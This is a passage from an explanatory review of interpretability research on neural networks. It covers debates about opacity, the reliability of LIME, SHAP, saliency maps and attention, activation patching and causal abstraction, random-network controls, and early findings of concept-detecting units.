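Σ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ‖θᵃ‖₀,

where yᵢᵒ is the original network's output for case i, yᵢᵃ is the approximation's output, and ℓ measures the difference between them. The last term counts the approximation's nonzero parameters, and λ sets how much each one costs. Methods that remove 19 of every 20 parameters often reduce performance only slightly, but they would still leave 50,000 of a million. The formula also inherits the weakness of counting parameters. It would impose a large penalty on the million-input majority vote, which one sentence describes completely.

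### Is it enough to understand how a network learns?

If a large network is opaque only when it has no short summary, we need to know whether trained networks have one. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that they do. They reject the comparison with a gas because its molecules are interchangeable and keep the effects of past events only briefly, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry the effects of experiences from long ago. They think much the same is true of trained artificial networks. They also cite estimates that people recognise about 30,000 categories of object and know more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

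A system that stores as much information as a large language model could not have a very short complete description, but people can understand something without a complete description of it. Nobody can reduce a telephone directory to three rules, yet anyone can learn that it is in alphabetical order and use this to find a number. Similarly, a language model might store millions of unrelated facts but retrieve them through a few mechanisms. Researchers have to study trained models to find out whether this is so.

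Lillicrap and Kording propose understanding networks through their architecture (how the neurons connect), their objective (the measure of error that training reduces) and their learning rule (how each error changes the weights). All three fit into a few equations. Engineers who know them can build variants for other tasks, whereas the weights alone are useful for little besides the original task. Lillicrap and Kording want neuroscientists to take the same approach and ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

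The argument from opacity does not undermine this kind of understanding, but this understanding doesn't answer the questions that led people to call networks black boxes. The same architecture, objective and learning rule can produce a network that recognises cats or one that recognises tumours, depending on the data. A hospital needs facts about the trained network to determine whether it is responding to the tumour or to a mark that one scanner leaves on its images.

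### What has the network learned?

As Søgaard reports, the philosopher Florian Boge distinguished two kinds of opacity in 2022. How-opacity concerns the way a network changes in response to data, and what-opacity concerns "what was learned". Boge argued that what-opacity cannot be reduced to how-opacity and is unique to deep networks. For example, physicists who train a network to recognise collisions that produced a certain particle may know exactly how training changes the weights without knowing which physical quantity the network has learned to calculate from the detector readings.

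Søgaard doubts that any kind of opacity is unique to deep networks, since people say similar things about other learning methods. Whether what-opacity is permanent matters more than whether it is unique. The physicists could remove all information about the particle's mass from the data and see whether the network still performed well. If it didn't, they would have evidence that it had relied on mass. But they have to think of mass first, and if the network relies on a quantity that nobody has named, they may not know what to test.

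*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives conditions, adapted from the philosopher Harding, for saying that a network represents something. A pattern of activations represents snow in a photograph if it carries information about whether there is snow, if removing that information makes the network perform worse, and if the pattern can also misrepresent. The last condition means that if researchers insert the pattern while the network processes a photograph without snow, the network should become more likely to treat the photograph as snowy. Researchers can test all these conditions without knowing every operation in the network.

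Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that scientists can learn about the world from a network even if they do not fully understand the network. What usually prevents them is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon. She compares three networks that she considers equally opaque:

- One detects skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that the appearance of a mole is evidence of cancer, so the link is strong and they can learn from the network.
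- Deep Patient, which learned from the records of more than 700,000 patients, predicts 78 medical conditions. It was unexpectedly bad at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes in routine check-ups, so having had the test says little about a patient. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests instead of the causes of disease.
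- The last guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. When shown five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose for dating profiles. Here the link is very weak.

The networks are equally opaque, but scientists can learn more from some than from others, so Sullivan concludes that opacity is not the main obstacle.

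Sullivan's examples show that an opaque model can be scientifically useful, but not that opacity is unimportant. Medical evidence that the appearance of moles matters does not establish that the network uses the right aspects of it. To check that, researchers have to find out what the network responds to. Sullivan accepts that people would learn little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. For the other knowledge they need, she relies on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. Søgaard cites research suggesting that such maps are unreliable. If he is right, reducing link uncertainty will often require a better understanding of the network itself. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* raises the underlying question of how scientists can transfer understanding from a model to its target if they do not understand the model.

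Philosophers who have since written about mechanistic interpretability generally take the project seriously but do not consider it a finished solution. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it depends on a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which holds that people can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise to new data. This contradicts the conclusion of the argument from opacity. They do not claim to have proved the conjecture, and it would be hard to refute, because a failure to understand some network might only mean that the methods were poor. Researchers can gradually support it, however, by finding algorithms that people can understand. The conjecture does not cover everything in a network, since some answers may come from memorised examples or unreliable rules of thumb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that no explanation is best for all purposes, because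 the right amount of detail depends on what people want to do with the explanation.

Gim, in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI*, applies Boge's distinction to existing explanation methods and argues that many of them leave the structure a network has learned largely unresolved. Gim concludes that trusting a network on the basis of an explanation requires access to the learned structures that produce its outputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Williams, Oldenburg, Søgaard and colleagues argue that the field still needs philosophers' help to clarify its concepts and refine its methods. These objections concern how much researchers have explained and how well, including how much of a model they can trace and whether other explanations would fit equally well. None of the objections depends on premise 2 or premise 5.

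### How did training produce the network?

Even a complete account of what a network does would not explain how it came to do it. Søgaard uses a thought experiment to show that these two questions are independent. A network's random initial parameters could, by extraordinary luck, exactly match the parameters that another network reached through training. Both networks would be equally easy or hard to interpret, although only one had learned from data.

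Training-opacity can affect very small networks. Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, that both start at 0. Given an example with values x₁ and x₂, it outputs yes when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above 0. Whenever it wrongly outputs no, training adds x₁ to w₁ and x₂ to w₂. The correct answer is yes for both example A, with values (2, 1), and example B, with values (1, 2).

| Order of training | Weights after the first example | Final weights | Answer for a new case, (1, −1) |
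|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | Yes |
| B, then A | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | No |

After training on the first example, the network already gets the second one right, so the second changes nothing. Both orders produce networks that are correct on the training data, but the networks give different outputs for the new case because one was influenced only by A and the other only by B.

The example also shows that training-opacity need not be permanent, since anyone with a record of the order can explain both weights. Søgaard agrees that a network's training history is inaccessible only when nobody has kept it, and points out that nobody could produce a comparable record of everything that shaped a human doctor's judgement. He also notes that incremental training does not always cause training-opacity, because the tree-learning program ID5R reaches the same tree whatever order the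 data comes in. Training-opacity can also come from the random starting parameters, which can affect the result even if every training step uses all the data.

A full record of a large network's training would be too long to read. If training changes a million parameters a million times, there are a trillion changes, and by Søgaard's estimate a summary would have to cover a million times as many interactions. Size therefore contributes to training-opacity when training is incremental, but not in naive Bayes. Developers can avoid storing every change by saving the code, the starting parameters and the order of the data, and rerunning the training. But this only reproduces the network, and does not show which data gave it a particular ability.

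Influence functions are meant to answer that question. They estimate how a network's error on one case would change if a particular training example had counted slightly more or less. The usual version works from the finished network and does not use the order of training, so it can miss effects like the one in the table. According to Søgaard, methods that attribute outputs to training data are generally unreliable and hard to evaluate. Two networks trained with the same code on the same data in the same order can still be influenced by different examples if their random starting parameters differ, so an influence estimate for one may not hold for the other.

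Researchers can also save copies of a network during training and look for features or circuits in each copy. This can show when a mechanism appears and whether it forms gradually or suddenly. To find out why it appears, they have to change the data or the training procedure and see whether it still forms. Much of this work remains to be done. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and notes that the field has concentrated on which mechanisms trained networks contain, not on how and why those mechanisms form.

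## Can an explanation of a network be faithful to what it computes?

People may not need to follow every operation to understand a network, but the shorter account they rely on has to be true. Rudin argued that it can't be entirely true, because an explanatory model that matched the original perfectly would make the original unnecessary, and any other explanation is wrong about some inputs. If an explanation agrees with the black box 90% of the time, users who can't tell when it is wrong can't rely on it in any particular case.

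She also describes a worse failure, in which the explanation matches the model's output but gives the wrong reason for it. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could predict the scores fairly well from race, and its explanation for a high score would be that the person is black. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. It fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race still mattered after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race.

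COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, however, so a linear model fitted to it can give race a weight that COMPAS does not. Suppose a score falls steeply with age until 25 and barely changes afterwards. A straight line fitted to it will be too low for 18-year-olds. If one racial group includes more 18-year-old defendants, the linear model can improve its fit by adding points for that race, even though the score depends only on age. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

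High fidelity is therefore not enough. A faithful explanation also has to describe the computation that the model performs.

### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps work

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting words from an email, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a small linear model to those outputs, which only has to match the original model on inputs close to this email, and treats the words with the largest weights as the most important. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the fitting adds its own uncertainty, which users can easily overlook.

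*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which also gives each input feature a number for a particular prediction. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes the features as players in a game whose payout is the prediction. Each feature's number is its share of the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

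The shapes task shows how the division works. Red cylinders and blue boxes get 1 and the other two objects get 0, so the average is 0.5. A red box gets 0, which leaves −0.5 to divide between "red" and "box". Learning first that the object is red leaves the average at 0.5. Learning next that it is a box lowers the average to 0, so "box" gets the full −0.5. In the opposite order, "red" gets it. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each feature −0.25.

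SHAP and LIME use only a network's outputs, so each gives the same explanation for both networks that solved this task, although the networks work differently. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one method in a broad class divides credit for an output among the inputs while meeting several desirable conditions, but this guarantee does not concern how the network computes that output.

Saliency maps use the network's weights. The simplest kind shows, for each pixel, how much the network's score for a label such as "bird" would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. Rudin objects that a map of the important pixels leaves out what the network does with them. In her example, a photograph's map for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as its map for "transverse flute".

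### Saliency maps of networks with random weights

If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network's learned weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet, and smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothes. In Inception v3, they randomized the weights one block at a time, starting at the output, until all 17 blocks were random, and compared the new maps with the originals at each stage.

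When the network's weights were randomized, plain gradient maps changed, and so did the maps from GradCAM, which highlights broad regions using the last convolutional layer. The maps from Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, stayed the same even when every weight was random. So did the maps from Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps together. An engineer using either of these last two methods to look for a fault would see the same picture whether the network worked or not.

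In maps made by multiplying the gradient by the input, the outline of the bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon had no correlation with the original. The outline comes from the photograph, because multiplying a photograph by almost anything leaves some of it visible. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no neural network, and its pictures looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps.

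Adebayo and colleagues then trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised over 95% of the training examples but could only guess on new images. Guided BackProp still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They present their tests as a minimum requirement. A method that fails them is unsuitable for debugging, but a map that changes with the weights can still mislead people about how the network works.

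Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, changed the image rather than the network. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network classified correctly and randomly moved each pixel value up or down by a small fixed amount. The network's classifications stayed the same, but on average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 pixels ranked most important before the change were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This was true of all three explanation methods they tried. Deliberately chosen changes had larger effects. In one photograph, such changes moved the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud above it.

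This is weaker evidence against the methods than the random-weight test. As Ghorbani and colleagues point out, a gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one input, and that sensitivity differs between two nearly identical photographs. A map that is accurate for one image can therefore be a poor guide to the next.

### Is attention an explanation?

Attention mechanisms seemed to offer a more direct explanation for networks that process text. They give each word a weight, and the prediction depends on the weighted average of the words' representations. Many researchers displayed these weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reason for the prediction.

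Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this on recurrent networks, an older design that processes words in sequence. They ranked the words by attention and by how strongly the output responded to each word, then measured the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. The correlation was about 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. For a simpler network that processed each word separately, it was about 0.65 on both.

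Jain and Wallace also searched for different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. One network rated a film review as negative with most of its attention on "waste". When they moved the attention to "was", the output stayed at 0.01. They suggest that this happens because a recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the representation at "was" may already contain much of the relevant information from "waste".

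Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the experiment allowed too much freedom. Jain and Wallace set the weights separately for each review, but a real network has to compute them using the same parameters for every review. An average film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights would be expected to produce the same output. Some of the tasks were also poor tests of whether attention explains a network's answers, because the network barely needed attention to do them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word equal weight, the newsgroup classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934.

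They then trained complete networks to give the same answers as the originals with attention as different as possible. This was still possible, though the differences were less extreme. To compare the two sets of weights, they passed each to a simple model that processed every word separately and had to use the weights it received. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
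|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights clearly contain information about which words matter for the task, but this does not establish that the original network's answer depended on those words, as a faithful explanation would have to. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that their results should make researchers hesitate to treat attention as the one true account of a prediction. They defend the weaker claim that attention can provide an explanation, even if it is not the only one.

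*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which words mattered should use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose, instead of attention. They would still need to choose a saliency method that passes tests like those of Adebayo and colleagues.

### Testing an explanation by intervening

These experiments support Rudin's complaint about the tools of the time. Her general argument is weaker, because it assumes that an explanation must imitate the model's outputs. For example, the statement "this program sorts the names before it removes duplicates" could not replace the program, but it may be completely true. A programmer can check it by stopping the program halfway or by changing the sorted list and seeing what happens next.

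Researchers do something similar to networks with activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs:

1. A language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher saves its activations.
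2. It completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome".
3. It processes the Colosseum sentence again, but the researcher replaces the activation at one layer and one word with the saved one.

If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to change the answer in this context. If nothing changes, the relevant information was probably elsewhere. Researchers repeat the test over many layers, words and pairs of sentences.

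Causal abstraction uses such tests to judge whole explanations. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) describes the goal as algorithms that people can understand and that are "faithful simplifications" of a network's low-level details. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm and specifies which activations correspond to each of its variables. If the algorithm is right, changing one of its variables should have the same effect as patching the corresponding activations.

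Two small networks each add three numbers, a, b and c. Each has two hidden neurons, h₁ and h₂, and outputs the sum of their values. The hypothesis is that the network first adds a and b, stores the result in h₁, and then adds c.

| | Network P | Network Q |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | a + b | a |
| h₂ | c | b + c |
| Output for 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Output for 1, 2, 3 with h₁ copied from a run on 4, 5, 6 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

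The hypothesis predicts 12, because the intermediate sum should become 4 + 5 while c stays at 3. This prediction is correct for P but not for Q. LIME and SHAP could not distinguish the two networks, because they give the same output for every input.

Rudin could reply that this hypothesis also predicts every output, so people should use it and discard the network. That reply would not apply to an explanation that is true of one step but doesn't cover the rest. If P passed the intermediate sum and c to a million further neurons that nobody understood, it could still be true that P uses a and b only through their sum. A researcher could test this by copying h₁ from a run where a and b are 4 and 5, then from one where they are 2 and 7, and checking that the output is the same. The claim would be too incomplete to replace the network, but it would not be wrong about any input. Rudin's argument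 therefore does not show that every separate explanation must be false.

A true explanation of one step may be of little use to a defendant who wants to know the whole reason for a score. Even good explanations of large models are usually approximate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim as approximate causal abstraction, which does not require an explanation to match the network exactly.

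In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) measure how well the algorithm matches the network by interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of patches after which the network's output agrees with the algorithm's prediction. They say that 100% is uncommon, and they got about 85% in earlier work on how the language model Alpaca solves a simple reasoning task. Rudin's objection to an explanation that is wrong a tenth of the time applies here too, but these errors have been measured and belong to one particular explanation, and a better one might make fewer.

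### When a patch creates the effect it finds

A successful patch does not always show how the network normally works. Researchers often patch a direction that runs across several neurons, because networks may store features that way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) warns that patching such a direction can activate a pathway the network does not normally use.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues work through a small example from this dispute. A network has three hidden neurons and returns its input x. The first neuron equals x but has an outgoing weight of 0. The second is always 0 but has an outgoing weight of 2. The third equals x and has an outgoing weight of 1, so it alone produces the output. For an input of 1 the activations are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5 they are (5, 0, 5).

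Now suppose a researcher patches the direction that weights the first two neurons equally, copying its value from the run on 5 into the run on 1. The activations become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is what one would expect if that direction carried the value of x. Yet the first neuron has no effect on the output, and the second is never active in a normal run.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* proposes patching only the part of a direction that affects the next layer, and doubting the result if the effect disappears. Wu and colleagues show that this check can reject a correct answer. Applied to the third neuron, which carries x, it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. They regard the supposed illusions as discoveries about how networks distribute information. They also doubt that the paper found many illusions in practice, because patching in its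 experiment on GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted answer at most 4.2% of the time.

Their objection shows that the check is too strict, but the misleading patch is still a poor description of the network's normal behaviour. In this example, ablation shows that the network relies on the third neuron and not the second, because setting the second to zero changes nothing and setting the third to zero makes every output zero. Patching shows that changing some activations can produce a behaviour, but researchers also need evidence that the network relies on those activations in ordinary runs. Ablation can mislead too, because other parts of a large network sometimes compensate for the part removed.

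### Random networks as a control

Methods that examine a network's internals can also fail the test that Guided BackProp failed. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few features from a large learned dictionary. They trained the autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights.

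Heap and colleagues scored each feature by having another language model describe it from examples, then use the description to judge whether the words marked in other text were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for trained and random versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model and differed more for small models. To check the scoring, they gave a trained model fresh random numbers each time a word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

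A random network still represents "dog" in much the same way whenever it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for "dog" and another model can describe it correctly. The description may be true, but it gives no information about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they counted the distinct words that activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, whereas features in random models mostly kept responding to only one or a few. They conclude that high average scores are not enough evidence of learned computation, without claiming that sparse autoencoders find nothing real.

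Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language models trained and randomised parts of the autoencoders instead. Some versions had fixed random feature directions, and others had random rules for when a feature was active. In a third kind, the directions could move during training, but only within about 37 degrees of a random starting point. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of whether changing features changes the model's answers in the intended way, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

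The editing result is more worrying, because interventions were supposed to provide better evidence than plausible descriptions. The control is not completely random, though, because in a space with thousands of dimensions, training can fit a direction to the data substantially without moving it more than 37 degrees. Good reconstruction is also poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial data from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of their two settings, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

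*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such results as a general statistical problem. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" related to human emotions because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. The paper reports a similar experiment on the language model BERT with its weights all random. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations predicted better than chance whether sentences from film reviews were positive. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activations still contained information about the words.

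Causal abstraction has the same weakness. Sutter and colleagues found causal explanations of random networks. The risk is greatest when researchers allow very complicated mappings between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations, because the mapping can then do the computation that they attribute to the network. Restricting the mappings reduces this risk, but more than one explanation may still fit.

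Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems one by one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of the fixes so far, such as limiting the power of classifiers and comparing results with random baselines, are statistical controls under other names, and that researchers should use them routinely. It recommends repeating each analysis on a suitable alternative: a network with random weights, the original network with one block randomized, a partly trained copy, or the original network with shuffled labels. Each alternative rules out a different explanation for a result. Randomizing one block, for instance, can test whether the result depends on what that block learned.

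Comparing the trained network with random versions of it removed some false discoveries made by classifiers trained on activations, and made the remaining effects much smaller. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 random versions, the p-value is 1/21, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Most of these controls require no retraining and take little compute, even for large models. Researchers should also state whether they are claiming that a classifier can find a concept in the activations or that the network uses it, because evidence for the first claim does not establish the second.

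## What interpretable parts had already been found in networks before 2020?

Researchers had been finding hidden units that matched human concepts for years before Besold and Uckelman called any such match accidental or misleading in 2018. One of the best-known findings included a control with random weights. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a network with a billion connections on unlabeled single frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned only to encode and reconstruct each image.

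To look for a face detector, the researchers ran 37,000 test images through the network, 13,026 of them faces and the rest other objects. For each neuron, they tried 20 activation thresholds and kept the threshold that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the best neuron in the same network before training. Always answering "no face" would be right 64.8% of the time. The same procedure found a neuron for cat faces and one for human bodies, which were about 75% and 77% accurate.

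Le and colleagues then computed the image that would activate the face neuron most, and it looked like a face. The neuron also kept responding when they resized the faces or turned them sideways. When they retrained the network without images of faces, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%.

They chose the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to score it, which slightly inflates the result, but the untrained network had the same advantage. The neuron still misclassified almost one image in five. Because they picked the best neuron for each concept, the result doesn't show what the other neurons do.

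### Detectors for dogs, lamps and fur

Most later work on images used convolutional networks, in which a unit applies the same weights at every position, so its activations form a map of where in the image it responded. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activations back to the pixels by running the layers in reverse. They did this for the nine strongest responses of randomly chosen units in a network trained on ImageNet. Second-layer units responded to corners and edges, third-layer units to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer units to things like dog faces and birds' legs. In the fifth layer, the tracing showed that one unit was responding to the grass in the background of its nine images, which had seemed to have little in common.

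This method discards negative values at each layer, as Guided BackProp does, so its pictures need independent support. Zeiler and Fergus tested some of them by sliding a grey square over photographs. When the square covered a dog's face, the unit whose picture showed a dog's face became less active, and the network's probability for "pomeranian" dropped. In another photograph, the most active unit responded to lettering on a car, but the classification depended most on the wheel. So a unit can have a clear meaning without being the main reason for the answer. These are only examples, though, and don't show how many units are like this.

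Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, counted how many units in a network responded to something people could name. The network sorted photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. For each unit, they showed crowd workers the 60 images that activated it most, cropped to the regions it responded to. The workers named what the regions had in common and marked any that did not fit. In each layer, around 60% of units had a name that fitted more than three quarters of their regions.

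In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units detected objects, although the training data had labels only for scenes. Fifteen detected buildings, and six detected different types of lamp. The number of units for each object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue to a scene, but at only 0.54 with how common the object was. This suggests that the detectors formed because they helped with the task. But the workers saw only each unit's strongest responses, so a unit that responded strongly to lamps and a little less strongly to many other things could still have 60 lamps at the top of its list.

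Photographs also contain many things at once, which makes it hard to tell what a unit is responding to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, generated images instead. They started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Without restrictions, this produces meaningless fine-grained patterns that strongly activate the unit. To prevent this, they shifted, rotated and resized the image slightly at each step, so that only patterns that still activated the unit after these changes could build up.

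A single image generated to activate a unit can give a misleading idea of what the unit responds to. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found one unit whose generated image looked like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they generated several images that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes, but all had fur-like texture. Photographs that activated the unit mostly confirmed that it responded to this texture, and one of them showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. They published images for every unit in GoogLeNet, another network trained on ImageNet, but the images did not explain every unit, since some units responded to odd mixtures, such as cats, foxes and cars.

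### Network Dissection

These studies relied on people to say what a unit meant. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the human judge with a score. They merged five sets of labelled images into one called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. The method then works as follows:

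1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked regions with the pixels labelled for each concept.

The score for unit k and concept c is

IoU = Σ|Mₖ ∩ L_c| / Σ|Mₖ ∪ L_c|,

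where Mₖ is the unit's region in an image, L_c is the concept's region, and the sums run over the images. Suppose a unit's regions cover 1,000 pixels in total, lamps cover 1,500, and 400 pixels belong to both. The score is 400/2,100, or about 0.19. A unit counts as a detector for its highest-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04.

This threshold is low. Two regions of equal size pass it if they share about 8% of their area. But units' scores are limited because the units are active so rarely. If a concept covers 5% of the pixels and a unit is active on 0.5%, the score cannot exceed 0.1, even if the unit is active only within the concept.

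A later test suggests that a unit with a modest score can still be a useful detector. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) used a similar method on VGG-16, a larger network trained on scenes, and found a unit that scored 0.09 for aeroplanes. On ImageNet photographs, which the network had not seen in training, a single threshold on this unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

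The 512 units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 parts. These are counts of concepts, and several units can match the same one, so they don't reveal what share of units is interpretable. For that, human ratings are more useful. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, give the number of units in AlexNet, an early image network, for which raters accepted a description written by a person:

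| Layer | Units | Interpretable to raters | Colour, texture or material | Part, object or scene | Automatic label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 (59%) | 55 | 2 | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 (49%) | 100 | 26 | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 (64%) | 110 | 137 | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 (67%) | 100 | 158 | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 (76%) | 43 | 151 | 71% |

The last column shows how often raters also accepted Network Dissection's label for these interpretable units. The labels were often wrong in the early layers, partly because Broden had too few words for simple patterns. The method's label could also differ from the one people chose, such as "chequered" for a unit that people labelled "windows". The method keeps only the best label for each unit, so it can't show that the unit responds to nothing else.

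With more than a thousand concepts to choose from, some matches might be luck. Christian Szegedy and colleagues had also reported in 2013 that random mixtures of units looked just as meaningful as single units, in which case there would be little point in naming single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer, which means replacing each unit with a weighted mixture of all of them in a way that loses no information. Take two units, a for lamps and b for beds. A 45-degree rotation gives

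u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (b − a)/√2.

For a lamp, a is 1 and b is 0, so u is 0.71 and v is −0.71. For a bed, u and v are both 0.71. The new unit u responds equally to lamps and beds, so it is a poor detector of either. But the next layer can still recover the lamp signal, because a = (u − v)/√2.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to all 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. If the next layer reverses the rotation, the network gives exactly the same outputs. They also retrained the later layers from scratch, and the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotated units and 51.9% with the original ones.

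The search covered just as many concepts after the rotation, so luck cannot explain most of the original matches. Training had aligned some concepts with single units. The experiment also shows that two layers can contain the same information even if one has far fewer interpretable units, so a shortage of such units is not evidence that a layer lacks meaningful structure. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random mixtures of units often seemed interpretable, though less often than single units.

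The number of detectors depends on how a network is trained. A network that learned to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, significantly reduced the number of detectors even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

### Quotation marks, sentiment and grammar

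Researchers found interpretable units in language networks too. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the source code of Linux. These networks have memory cells that can keep a value from one character to the next. The researchers coloured the text by each cell's value to look for patterns. One cell was on inside quotation marks, and another tracked the length of the line, starting with a high value that fell with every character. Others followed comments or the depth of indentation in code.

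The quotation cell stayed active through a passage of about 230 characters, although training could not directly use connections more than 100 characters apart, so the cell had apparently learned something general about quotations. Still, people picked out these few cells by eye, and observing them does not establish that the network's predictions depended on them.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) went further by changing a unit's value. They trained a network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then trained a simple classifier to tell positive reviews from negative ones using the units' final values, with a penalty that favoured using few units. One unit stood out, and a threshold on it alone correctly classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews, compared with 92.88% for a classifier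 that used all 4,096 units.

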